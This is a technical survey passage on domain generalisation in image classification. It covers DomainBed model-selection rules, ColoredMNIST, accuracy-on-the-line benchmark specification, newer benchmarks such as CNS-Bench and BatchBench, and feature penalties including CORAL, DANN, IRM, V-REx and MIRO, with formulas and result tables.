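The collection *WILDS* draws its domains from practical applications. The domains differ by hospital in Camelyon17 (tissue images), by camera in iWildCam, by year and region in a set of satellite images, by user in product reviews, and by repository in program code. *WILDS* also includes subpopulation shift, for example in CivilComments, a set of online comments that mention various demographic groups.

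### Equal tuning for every method

By 2020, researchers had claimed better accuracy on new domains for dozens of methods, but they had tested them with different networks, tuning and rules for choosing the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testbed, to compare ERM with eight of these methods. For each method and each left-out domain, they tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the weight of the penalty. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits to show how much of a method's score came from luck in the search. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

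The 20 settings give 20 candidate networks, and DomainBed compares three rules for choosing among them:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on set-aside pictures from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* repeats the leave-one-out procedure inside the training data. If sketches are the test domain, each setting trains three further networks, which leave out photographs, paintings and cartoons respectively. The setting with the best average on the omitted domains then trains a final network on all three.
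- *Oracle selection* picks the network with the highest accuracy on labelled pictures from the test domain.

Oracle selection uses labels from the test domain to choose a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, because those labels would not exist in real use. They include it to show what better selection might achieve, but evaluate each hyperparameter setting only once, at the end of training, so that the labels cannot also be used to decide when to stop.

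The next table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets for ERM and five of the alternatives. Mixup here blends images from different domains. CORAL and MMD penalise differences between the domains' features, DANN trains features that do not reveal the domain, and IRM is designed to learn features on which the same final layer works best in every domain.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle |
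|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat ERM by more than a point under any rule. ERM also scored higher than earlier published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare them. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might gain from the same changes. The 2021 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports that a newer method, RSC, scored higher than their ERM on PACS (87.8% against 85.5%). *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the main result, that no method beat ERM by more than a point, as the motivation for a similar comparison on data that combine several kinds of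 input.

The rankings change with the selection rule. IRM is eighth of the nine methods under training-domain validation but second under oracle selection, while MMD leads under both leave-one-domain-out validation and oracle selection. IRM's rise and MMD's lead both come from ColoredMNIST. Without that dataset, both methods fall behind ERM under all three rules, and CORAL ranks first under each, 0.3 to 0.8 points ahead of ERM. A lead of that size could be due to chance, especially for the best of the eight methods compared with ERM, but it is more consistent than it appears in the published averages.

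### Why one dataset changes the ranking

ColoredMNIST has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* describes how its makers flip 25% of the labels and then colour each digit red or green to match its label with a chosen probability. In DomainBed, colour matches the label on 90%, 80% and 10% of the pictures in the three domains. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be at most 75% accurate in any domain because of the flipped labels.

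When the third domain is the test domain, a classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training pictures on average, but on 10% of the test pictures. Training-domain validation ranks it above the shape classifier, and all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% with this selection method. With oracle selection, IRM reached 65.2% and MMD 50.2%, compared with 30.0% for ERM. Some of the IRM networks had therefore learned to rely mainly on shape, but validation on the training domains did not select them.

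When one of the other two domains is the test domain, the training data contain opposite colour rules that nearly cancel, so ERM learns the shapes and reaches about 73%. The average of 52.0% therefore combines two near-optimal results with one complete failure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports a related experiment in which adding a training domain with the usual colour rule left accuracy in the reversed domain far below accuracy in the others, but adding one with a mostly reversed rule removed most of the gap.

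Leave-one-domain-out validation fails differently, because it can favour hyperparameters that prevent learning. If colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training domain and 10% in the other, a network trained on only one of them learns a colour rule that is mostly wrong in the other. It would score about 10% or 20% in validation, depending on which domain is held out, whereas a network that had learned nothing would score 50%. Selecting such hyperparameters probably explains why ERM fell from about 73% to 46% on these two test domains. ColoredMNIST also accounts for most of the 3.2-point drop in ERM's overall average under this validation method.

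Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that anyone who proposes a method for new domains should also specify how to select its models. The ColoredMNIST results support this, because a penalty can produce the right features in some networks but bring no gain if the selection rule discards those networks.

### Accuracy on the line

On many benchmarks, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. If each model is a point on a graph, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, the points lie close to a rising line:

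$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% is a larger change on this scale than a rise from 50% to 51%. The fit is nearly perfect on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to the original test images. But on Camelyon17, models with the same ID accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on images from the new hospital.

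Where the pattern holds, the best way to improve accuracy on new data is to improve ordinary accuracy, which ERM does well. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that ERM often wins because most benchmarks lack the kind of shift that makes spurious correlations harmful, not because these correlations matter little in practice. They call such benchmarks *misspecified* as tests of robustness to spurious correlations.

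Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses chest X-rays to show how a test on a new domain can miss a failure. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung also show the tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. If the test images come from another hospital where patients also have tubes, the network still does well, but it fails on patients who have not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

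### A test for well-specified benchmarks

An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition for a useful benchmark: correlations that do not reflect a cause must reverse in the new domain, or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. A small model shows what "sufficiently" might mean. Suppose a stable feature, such as shape, predicts the label with accuracy $s$ in every domain. A shortcut, such as colour, has accuracy $b$ in the training domains and $b'$ in the new one. If a classifier uses the shortcut on a random share $w$ of the pictures and the stable feature on the rest, then

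$$\text{ID} = (1-w)\,s + w\,b, \qquad \text{OOD} = (1-w)\,s + w\,b'$$

Among classifiers that differ only in $w$, the slope of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy is $(b'-s)/(b-s)$. When the shortcut is the better predictor in training ($b > s$), the slope is negative only if $b' < s$. On ColoredMNIST, tested on the reversed domain, $s = 0.75$, $b = 0.85$ and $b' = 0.10$, so OOD accuracy falls 6.5 points for each point gained in ID accuracy. If colour were still 80% accurate in the new domain, the slope would be $+0.5$, and classifiers that relied more on colour would score higher in both domains.

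Salaudeen and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which a distribution shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features. They show that when these conditions hold, the strong positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies, known as accuracy on the line, disappears. If many models evaluated on a benchmark show this correlation, the benchmark is therefore unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

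Few datasets meet this condition. According to Stanford HAI, many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS show accuracy on the line. ColoredMNIST meets the condition by construction when the reversed domain is the test domain. In the simple model, Waterbirds would also meet it if shape alone predicts the class with between 50% and 95% accuracy. Camelyon17 lacks a clear line, and Salaudeen and colleagues also found harmful spurious correlations in the text of CivilComments. They recommend looking for natural interventions for future benchmarks, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without anyone designing the change.

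One weakness of the test is that its result depends on the choice of models. In the equations above, a higher $s$ raises both accuracies, so if the models differ mainly in how well they recognise shapes, their two accuracies will be positively correlated even if the shortcut is harmful. A positive correlation is therefore weaker evidence against a benchmark when few of the models differ in their use of the shortcut.

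Judging a dataset only as a whole can also be too coarse, because a dataset that fails the test may contain a subset that is usable. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of test pictures on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half of the OOD test set. Such a search will find some of these pictures by chance, but the groups shared recognisable content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

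Whether a dataset is misspecified also depends on its purpose. Accuracy on the line is useful to someone who wants to know how a classifier will do at a new camera location. *NICO++* (2023) applies something close to the opposite standard to misspecification. It measures how much the pictures change between domains and how much the relation between pictures and labels changes, and counts it as an advantage that in its dataset the pictures change a lot and the relation changes little. By that standard ColoredMNIST is a poor benchmark, because the same red digit has a different probable label in each domain.

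By this argument, a tie with ERM on PACS or VLCS in DomainBed is weak evidence that a penalty fails to remove spurious correlations, because relying on them may reduce accuracy only slightly on those datasets. Better datasets would still leave a problem with model selection. If $b > s > b'$, a shortcut raises accuracy on the training domains and lowers it on the new one, so training-domain validation will select the wrong models on exactly the benchmarks that pass the test. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to consider other selection criteria. They also warn against averaging over datasets, which in DomainBed combined a strong effect on one dataset with weak effects on six.

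### Shifts of increasing severity

Tests usually treat a domain shift as either present or absent, but a shift such as snow can be light or heavy. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses generated images of ImageNet classes in which the shift increases gradually, covering 14 changes of style or weather at five levels of severity.

The pictures come from a diffusion model, which generates images from text. For each class and each shift, Dünkel and colleagues train a small set of additional weights that push the generator towards, for example, "dog in snow". They add these weights to the generator's own weights $\theta$ with a multiplier $s$:

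$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}$$

Raising $s$ adds more snow. The added weights are inactive in the early steps of generation, when the picture's layout forms, so the dog keeps roughly the same shape and position. A tester can therefore find a classifier's *failure point* for each picture, which is the lowest $s$ at which it no longer recognises the class. Two classifiers with the same average accuracy can have very different failure points if one loses accuracy steadily as snow is added and the other loses it abruptly in heavy snow.

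Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking changed with the type and severity of the shift. Self-supervised pre-training led to greater robustness than supervised pre-training on a larger dataset. The study compares architectures, sizes and kinds of pre-training, so it does not measure the effect of feature penalties.

Its main limit is that it uses generated pictures, which differ from real ImageNet photographs even without any shift, so a classifier may fail because of the generator rather than the snow. Heavy shifts can also erase the object. Dünkel and colleagues remove such pictures with a filter that compares each one with a description of its class and with the unshifted original. On pictures that people had checked, the filter caught 88% of those that no longer showed the class and wrongly removed 12% of those that did. The bad pictures it misses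 make classifiers look less robust than they are, while removing difficult but valid pictures makes them look more robust. Since the filter relies partly on features from a self-supervised network, it may also favour classifiers with similar features.

### Cells from unseen laboratories

*BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026) uses a naturally occurring shift. Microscope images of cells vary between laboratories, and between batches in the same laboratory, for non-biological reasons. The task is to recognise which of 2,000 chemical compounds the cells received. Eight laboratories supply the training images, a ninth supplies images for model selection, and four others supply a private test set.

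Methods may adapt to the unlabelled test images before predicting, which leave-one-domain-out tests on PACS do not allow. AdaBN, for example, replaces the averages and variances that normalise the network's internal signals with values calculated from the test images. ARM-BN also trains the network to work with values calculated this way. The other two alternatives to ERM in the next table, DANN and Deep CORAL, are feature regularisers. "Controls" are eight compounds with strong effects and thousands of training images each, "reference" compounds are a standard library of 293, and "rare" compounds have about 12 public images each.

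| Method | All test images | Controls | Reference | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.5% | 46.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DANN | 17.0% | 46.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Deep CORAL | 20.1% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| AdaBN | 24.4% | 64.6% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| ARM-BN | 26.0% | 66.5% | 3.5% | 0.4% |

Topf and colleagues found that Deep CORAL, which trains for domain-invariant features, scored 2.6 points higher than ERM overall. It also nearly tripled accuracy on the reference compounds, a difference several times larger than the variation between its three runs. These results contradict their statement, for which they cite DANN, that such training does not improve on ERM. Adapting to the test images helped more overall, mostly because of the controls.

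The overall score is a poor measure of accuracy on most of the 2,000 compounds. Controls make up 36% of the test images but account for about 96% of ERM's correct answers. They make up 51% of the public images, so the test changes the class proportions as well as the laboratory. If the test set had the public proportions and ERM's accuracy in each group stayed the same, ERM would score 24.1%, almost as much as AdaBN scores on the actual test set. The controls also usually occupy fixed positions on the plates that hold the cells. If position affects the images in the same way everywhere, a network could use it as a shortcut to identify controls, even in the new laboratories.

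### Selection by feature geometry

Oracle selection needs labels that are usually unavailable, so a better rule would have to predict OOD accuracy from the training domain alone. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, try to do this from the arrangement of the features. They compute the features of in-domain images at each checkpoint saved during training. Within each class, they link two images if each is among the other's nearest neighbours.

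From each of the resulting graphs they calculate two numbers. With $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records the strength of its links, the *torsion* is

$$\tau = \sum_{\lambda_i > 0} \log \lambda_i$$

They interpret a low value as a sign of a simple, coherent class. The *curvature* of a link between pictures $u$ and $v$ is

$$\kappa(u,v) = 1 - \frac{W_1(\mu_u,\mu_v)}{d(u,v)}$$

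where $d(u,v)$ is their distance in the graph and $W_1(\mu_u,\mu_v)$ is the average distance one would have to move the neighbours of $u$ to turn them into the neighbours of $v$. High curvature means that linked pictures have much the same neighbours. GeoScore standardises both measures across the checkpoints of one training run and subtracts the average curvature from the average torsion, so a low score is good.

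Across checkpoints of networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy was $-0.88$ for torsion and $+0.68$ for curvature. Both correlations disappeared or reversed when Hazratian and Zia shuffled the labels or the features before building the graphs. Two simpler measures correlated more strongly with out-of-distribution accuracy: the length of the feature vectors ($-0.91$) and anisotropy, the degree to which the vectors favour some directions ($+0.93$).

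The method has had mixed results for selecting checkpoints. On the CIFAR-10 shifts, selecting by torsion alone gave the same checkpoint as the oracle, with 89.8% accuracy. GeoScore gave one with 86.3%, and curvature alone gave one with 71.3%. The best checkpoint was from epoch 199, apparently the end of training, so keeping the final network would have done as well as torsion. Features and accuracy both change during training, and this alone can produce strong correlations within a run. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, a dataset of corrupted images, the best checkpoint was from epoch 40. Selecting by torsion or GeoScore did not find it, but lost only about half a point of accuracy.

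Hazratian and Zia also do not report the most obvious alternative, selecting checkpoints by accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 validation pictures. This might work equally well, because CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10-C show accuracy on the line. Geometry would be most useful where selecting by validation accuracy fails, as on ColoredMNIST with the reversed domain left out. But a network that relies on colour might also form compact, well-connected classes there, because nearly all the training pictures with the same label have the same colour.

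## Which penalties on features help in a new domain, and how?

In leave-one-domain-out testing, training uses no pictures from the new domain, so a feature penalty depends on an assumption about how that domain relates to the data the network was trained on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that each method makes a different assumption, and that the training data cannot show whether it holds. CORAL and domain-adversarial training assume that features with the same distribution in every training domain will also suit a new one. IRM and V-REx assume that the relation between features and labels stays the same. A smoothness penalty assumes that the new domain is close to a training domain, and MIRO assumes that a pre-trained network already has suitable features.

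### Matching covariances

*CORAL*, short for correlation alignment, penalises differences between the covariances of two domains' features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, built it into the training of a deep network as

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_1 - C_2\rVert_F^2$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the covariance matrices of the two domains' features, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries.

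Suppose a network computes two features for pictures from two lakes, with covariances $\text{diag}(1,1)$ and $\text{diag}(3,1)$. The difference is $\text{diag}(-2,0)$, whose squared entries sum to 4. With $d=2$ the denominator is 16, so the penalty is $4/16 = 0.25$. Training can lower the penalty by replacing the first feature with one that varies equally at both lakes. But it can also halve both features and double the final-layer weights, which cuts the penalty to a sixteenth without changing the predictions. Sun and Saenko warn that minimising the penalty alone could map all pictures to a single point. They therefore train with the classification loss as well, and choose $\lambda$ so that the two losses are about equal at the end of training.

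CORAL was designed for *domain adaptation*, where the training data include unlabelled pictures from the target domain. It was tested on 31 kinds of office object in three domains (Amazon pictures and photographs from two kinds of camera), where it raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%. Without the penalty, the distance between the domains' covariances ended up at least 100 times larger. DomainBed's version has no target pictures, so it matches the training domains with one another. It also matches their average features as well as their covariances.

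Two distributions can have equal covariances and still differ. For example, a feature that is always $+1$ or $-1$ at one lake can have the same mean and variance as a feature that follows a bell curve at the other. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) lists this as a limitation of CORAL, but adds that the method works fairly well in practice.

### Domain-adversarial training

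A second network can detect differences that covariances miss. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach a domain classifier $D$ to the features and train it to guess which domain each picture comes from. The features $\phi$ and the label classifier $g$ train on the objective

$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\;\max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(g\circ\phi)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(D\circ\phi)$$

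so the features have to predict the label while making the domain hard to guess. A *gradient reversal layer* between $\phi$ and $D$ does this within ordinary training. It passes the features on unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Each step then improves the domain classifier and moves the features in the direction that makes its task harder. The method is usually called DANN, for domain-adversarial neural network.

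The justification is a bound from learning theory:

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \hat d + \beta + \text{sampling terms}$$

Here $\hat d$ measures how well a classifier can tell the domains apart. If the best domain classifier has error $e$, then $\hat d \approx 2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1.6 when it is wrong 10% of the time. $\beta$ is the lowest combined error any single classifier can reach on the two domains. DANN reduces the source error and $\hat d$, on the assumption that $\beta$ stays small.

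In a small example, Ganin and colleagues trained an ordinary network on two interlocking crescents of points and tested it on the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. It misclassified some of the rotated points. DANN, which was also trained on the rotated points without their labels, classified them all correctly.

The bound covers a target domain only if its unlabelled pictures were used in training. When DANN or CORAL matches photographs, paintings and cartoons with one another, the bound does not cover sketches. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, suspect that this is why such methods rarely beat ERM. They note that on DomainNet, CORAL was 46.6% to 59.8% accurate on four of the domains, but only 19.7% on infographics and 13.4% on quick drawings. These figures show that a large gap remains after matching,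 but they don't show that matching fails to help, because those two domains may be harder.

### When matching does harm

Perfectly matched features can still prevent any classifier from doing well in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number $x$. In the source domain, $x$ lies between $-1$ and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that range. In the target domain, $x$ lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. A classifier that answers 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ is right everywhere. Suppose the feature is $x+1$ in the source and $x-1$ in the target. Both domains then cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so $\hat d = 0$, but every feature value has opposite labels in the two domains. The error rates of any classifier that uses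 this feature therefore add up to 100% across the two domains, so the matching has raised $\beta$ from 0 to 1.

Giving the features the same distribution in both domains makes errors unavoidable when the class proportions differ. Suppose that 80% of the bird pictures from one lake show ducks, but only 20% of those from another do. If the features have the same distribution at both lakes, the predictions do too. A classifier that makes no mistakes at the first lake labels 80% of the pictures there as ducks, so it also labels 80% of the pictures from the second lake as ducks and is wrong on at least 60% of them. A different classifier can divide the errors differently between the lakes, but its two error rates still add up to at least 60%.

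Zhao and colleagues proved a general version for two classes. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number of classes:

$$\text{source error} + \text{target error} \;\ge\; \frac12\Big(\sqrt{J_{\text{labels}}} - \sqrt{J_{\text{features}}}\Big)^2$$

where $J$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much a distribution differs between the two domains. The result applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features. Closer matching then raises the minimum error. For the two lakes, the formula gives a minimum of no more than 14%, far below the 60% from the direct argument, but it also covers features that match only partly.

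The remedy that Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose is to match features within each class, so that ducks resemble ducks and grebes resemble grebes across domains. Without target labels they do this indirectly, by giving each source picture of class $y$ the weight

$$w_y = \frac{\text{share of class } y \text{ in the target}}{\text{share of class } y \text{ in the source}}$$

before matching. At the lakes, ducks would get a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and other birds a weight of 4. If the features of each class do match, one can estimate the weights from how often the classifier confuses each pair of classes in the source and how often it predicts each class in the target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report that this improved DANN and two similar methods, most of all when the class proportions differed greatly.

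In domain generalisation every training picture has a label, so class-by-class matching is simpler. CDANN, a variant of DANN, uses the labels when it matches the domains. In DomainBed it averaged 62.6% on the five datasets of natural images and drawings, compared with 63.1% for DANN and 63.8% for ERM. Either class proportions were not the main obstacle on these datasets, or the stricter matching did as much harm as good. Matching can still help when class proportions change. In the 2026 BatchBench test they changed along with the laboratory, and CORAL beat ERM by 2.6 points, though DANN did not beat ERM.

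### Invariant prediction

A feature may be more common in one domain than in another and still mean the same thing in both. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, therefore leaves the distribution of the features free. It looks for features on which the same final layer is the best one in every training domain. Checking the whole layer is impractical, so the usual version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's scores $f$ by a single number $w$ and tests whether $w=1$ is the best choice in each of the $m$ domains:

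$$\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in domain $e$. The penalty is zero when no domain's loss would fall if all scores became slightly larger or slightly smaller.

*V-REx*, which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces this penalty with the variance of the losses, $\lambda\,\text{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$. It assumes that a classifier based on the right features does equally well in every domain. Both penalties depend on the network's outputs and change the features only through the gradient, so they are feature regularisers only in a loose sense.

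### ColoredMNIST and its label noise

Arjovsky and colleagues built ColoredMNIST to show what IRM can do. They flipped 25% of the labels before colouring the digits, so the colour follows the flipped label and not the digit's shape (Shui, Wang and Gagné, 2021, *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*).

The design needs label noise because, without it, shape would predict the label perfectly and a network trained with ERM would gain little from using colour. With the noise, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, and colour does so 90% and 80% of the time in the first two domains. A network that uses both therefore does best on the training data by predicting from colour whenever the two disagree.

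A short calculation shows how the penalties work on these two domains. Write the two labels and the two colours as $\pm1$, and let a classifier's score be $s$ times the colour. In a domain where the colour matches the label with probability $p$, the derivative in IRM's penalty is

$$s\,\big(\sigma(s) - p\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

ERM sets $\sigma(s)$ to the average match of 0.85, which gives $s = 1.73$. The derivatives are then $-0.087$ and $+0.087$, and IRM's penalty is 0.0075. The losses in the two domains are 0.336 and 0.509, so V-REx's penalty is also 0.0075. A classifier that uses only the shape has $p = 0.75$ in both domains, so both penalties can be zero. But its average loss is 0.562, compared with 0.423 for the colour rule. IRM's objective is therefore lower for shape than for the best colour rule only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above about 20.

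Both penalties fail if the shortcut is equally strong in all training domains. If colour matched the label on 90% of the pictures in every domain, a colour classifier would have the same loss and the same best scale in each, and neither penalty would discourage it. Both penalties also fall to nearly zero once a network fits all its training labels, because every loss and every derivative is then close to zero.

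Another weakness of V-REx is that it penalises even the best possible classifier when one domain is harder than another. Suppose half of the pictures from one camera are too dark to recognise, and all pictures from another are clear. The best possible classifier gives both classes a probability of 50% on the dark pictures and is right about the rest. IRM's penalty on this classifier is zero, but V-REx's is 0.03 because the classifier's loss is 0.35 higher on the first camera's pictures. That is four times the penalty on the colour rule above.

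The next table compares results on ColoredMNIST with results on natural images and drawings, all from the first version of DomainBed. The last two columns are averages over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet.

| Method | ColoredMNIST, training-domain validation | ColoredMNIST, oracle | Other five, training-domain validation | Other five, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 58.5% | 63.8% | 65.3% |
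| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| DANN | 51.5% | 58.3% | 63.1% | 64.2% |
| CDANN | 51.9% | 62.0% | 62.6% | 64.3% |

With oracle selection, IRM beats ERM by 11.7 points on ColoredMNIST and comes within five points of the 75% ceiling. On the other five datasets, it averages about two points below ERM even with oracle selection, and DomainNet (36.0% against 41.6%) accounts for more than half of that gap. These results do not show that IRM helps where the domains differ mainly in style.

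### Smooth features

Many different feature maps can match the training domains perfectly, and some of them change abruptly between similar pictures. Shui and colleagues argue that such features break down in a new domain, and prove a bound that includes the smoothness of the features:

$$\text{error in new domain} \;\le\; \text{average training error} + \kappa + \alpha\,\varepsilon$$

Errors here are averages over the classes, so that common classes do not dominate. The other terms run from 0 to 1:

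- $\kappa$ is the largest remaining difference between two training domains in the features of one class.
- $\varepsilon$ is the distance, before any features are computed, between pictures of a class in the new domain and in the nearest training domain. It is 1 if the two sets of pictures do not overlap at all.
- $\alpha$ measures how easily one can tell apart the features of the two most different pictures.

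In an ordinary network, any two different feature vectors are perfectly distinguishable, so $\alpha = 1$. Shui and colleagues obtain smaller values by treating the features as $\phi(x)$ plus random noise. When $\phi$ changes more slowly with the pixels, the noisy features overlap more and $\alpha$ is smaller.

The bound is a weak guarantee, because overlap between features also causes mistakes on the training domains. The average training error is at least $(1-\alpha)/2$. Adding $\alpha\varepsilon$ to this minimum shows that the right-hand side is at least the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and one half. Photographs and sketches hardly overlap as sets of pixels, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1. The bound therefore cannot guarantee an error below 50%, so the case for the penalty depends on experiments.

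The penalty itself is simple. At each step, the method takes one picture from each training domain and blends them with random weights into a new picture $\tilde x$. It then adds

$$\lambda_1\,\Big\lVert \frac{\partial \phi(\tilde x)}{\partial \tilde x}\Big\rVert_F$$

to the loss, which discourages features that react strongly to small changes in the pixels. The blended pictures extend this smoothness to the space between the domains. One can add the penalty to ERM or to any method that matches domains. The next table gives average accuracy on left-out domains without and with it.

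| Base method | ColoredMNIST | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.9% → 54.5% | 77.7% → 79.7% | 54.7% → 55.9% |
| DANN | 51.1% → 55.7% | 79.2% → 81.6% | 56.1% → 58.3% |
| CDANN | 52.2% → 57.7% | 80.3% → 83.3% | 56.3% → 59.1% |
| IRM | 53.7% → 59.9% | 72.6% → 76.0% | 54.6% → 56.9% |

The penalty helped in all twelve comparisons, by 1.2 to 6.2 points. Shui and colleagues selected models on the training domains, so the gains do not depend on test labels. On PACS, accuracy first rose with $\lambda_1$ and then fell. One would expect this, because features that hardly change cannot distinguish the classes.

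However, Shui and colleagues' ERM baseline, a ResNet-18, scored only 77.7% on PACS and 54.7% on Office-Home, compared with 85.7% and 67.5% for the ResNet-50 in DomainBed. It is unclear how much the penalty would improve the stronger network's accuracy.

The gains on ColoredMNIST are also hard to attribute. In one experiment, networks with and without the penalty scored over 95% on the two training domains, although no general rule could exceed 90% in either. These scores must be accuracy on the training pictures, so the networks had memorised many of the flipped labels. The penalty raised accuracy on other colour rules by 3 to 5 points but did not prevent memorisation.

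### Staying close to pre-trained features

Networks in these tests usually start from weights pre-trained on a large dataset, and further training can damage the general features learned there. MIRO, Cha and colleagues' method, penalises the network for moving away from those features.

Its derivation starts from an imaginary oracle, a network $\phi^*$ whose features work in every possible domain. The aim is to maximise the *mutual information* $I(Z^*;Z)$ between the oracle's features $Z^*$ and the trained network's features $Z$, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Since no oracle exists, the pre-trained network $\phi^0$, with features $Z^0$, takes its place:

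$$I(Z^*;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Z^0 \mid Z)\big] \;-\; C\,\max_x \lVert\phi^*(x)-\phi^0(x)\rVert \;+\; H(Z^*)$$

Here $q$ is a model that predicts the pre-trained features from the current ones, $C$ is a constant and $H$ is entropy. Only the first term depends on the network being trained, so MIRO maximises that term. The middle term reflects the assumption that the pre-trained features are close to the oracle's. If they are far apart, the bound is loose, and staying close to the pre-trained features may not help.

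With a normal distribution for $q$, the penalty on one picture becomes

$$\lambda\sum_j\left[\log v_j + \frac{(z^0_j - z_j)^2}{v_j}\right]$$

where $z_j$ and $z^0_j$ are the current and pre-trained values of feature $j$, and $v_j$ is a variance that the method learns. The best value of $v_j$ is the average squared gap between the two, and the penalty then grows with the logarithm of that gap. Doubling a large gap costs no more than doubling a tiny one. The network can therefore change a few features a great deal while it keeps most of them nearly fixed. MIRO applies the penalty at several depths, and the learned variances were larger near the output, where features are more specific to the task.

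The gain depended strongly on the pre-trained network. These are average accuracies over the same five datasets:

| Pre-training | ERM | MIRO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels, ResNet-50 | 64.2% | 65.9% |
| ImageNet without labels (MoCo v3), ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| 400 million captioned pictures (CLIP), ResNet | 44.9% | 61.2% |
| 400 million captioned pictures (CLIP), vision transformer | 61.1% | 73.7% |
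| 3.6 billion Instagram pictures (SWAG), RegNet | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The two largest gains were on networks that ordinary training had damaged. The CLIP ResNet scored 44.9% with ERM, and with MIRO it still scored below the ImageNet network trained with ERM. The CLIP transformer and the SWAG network are stronger evidence because both scored well above the ImageNet network's best score when trained with MIRO, though the content of the pre-training images must also have contributed.

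Penalties that simply keep the network close to its starting point did not produce the same result. With the ImageNet ResNet-50, a penalty on the distance between the current and pre-trained weights (L²-SP) and an earlier penalty on changes in the features (DELTA) both averaged 63.6%, slightly below ERM. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps and does not change features directly, came close to MIRO. With the SWAG network, it raised ERM from 68.0% to 73.2%. Combining it with MIRO gave 77.3%, so the two methods seem to have partly different effects.

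MIRO's assumption fails most visibly on drawings, which are rare in ImageNet. With the ImageNet network, a larger $\lambda$ worsened results relative to ERM, most clearly when the left-out domain was cartoons or sketches. With CLIP and SWAG, a larger $\lambda$ helped.

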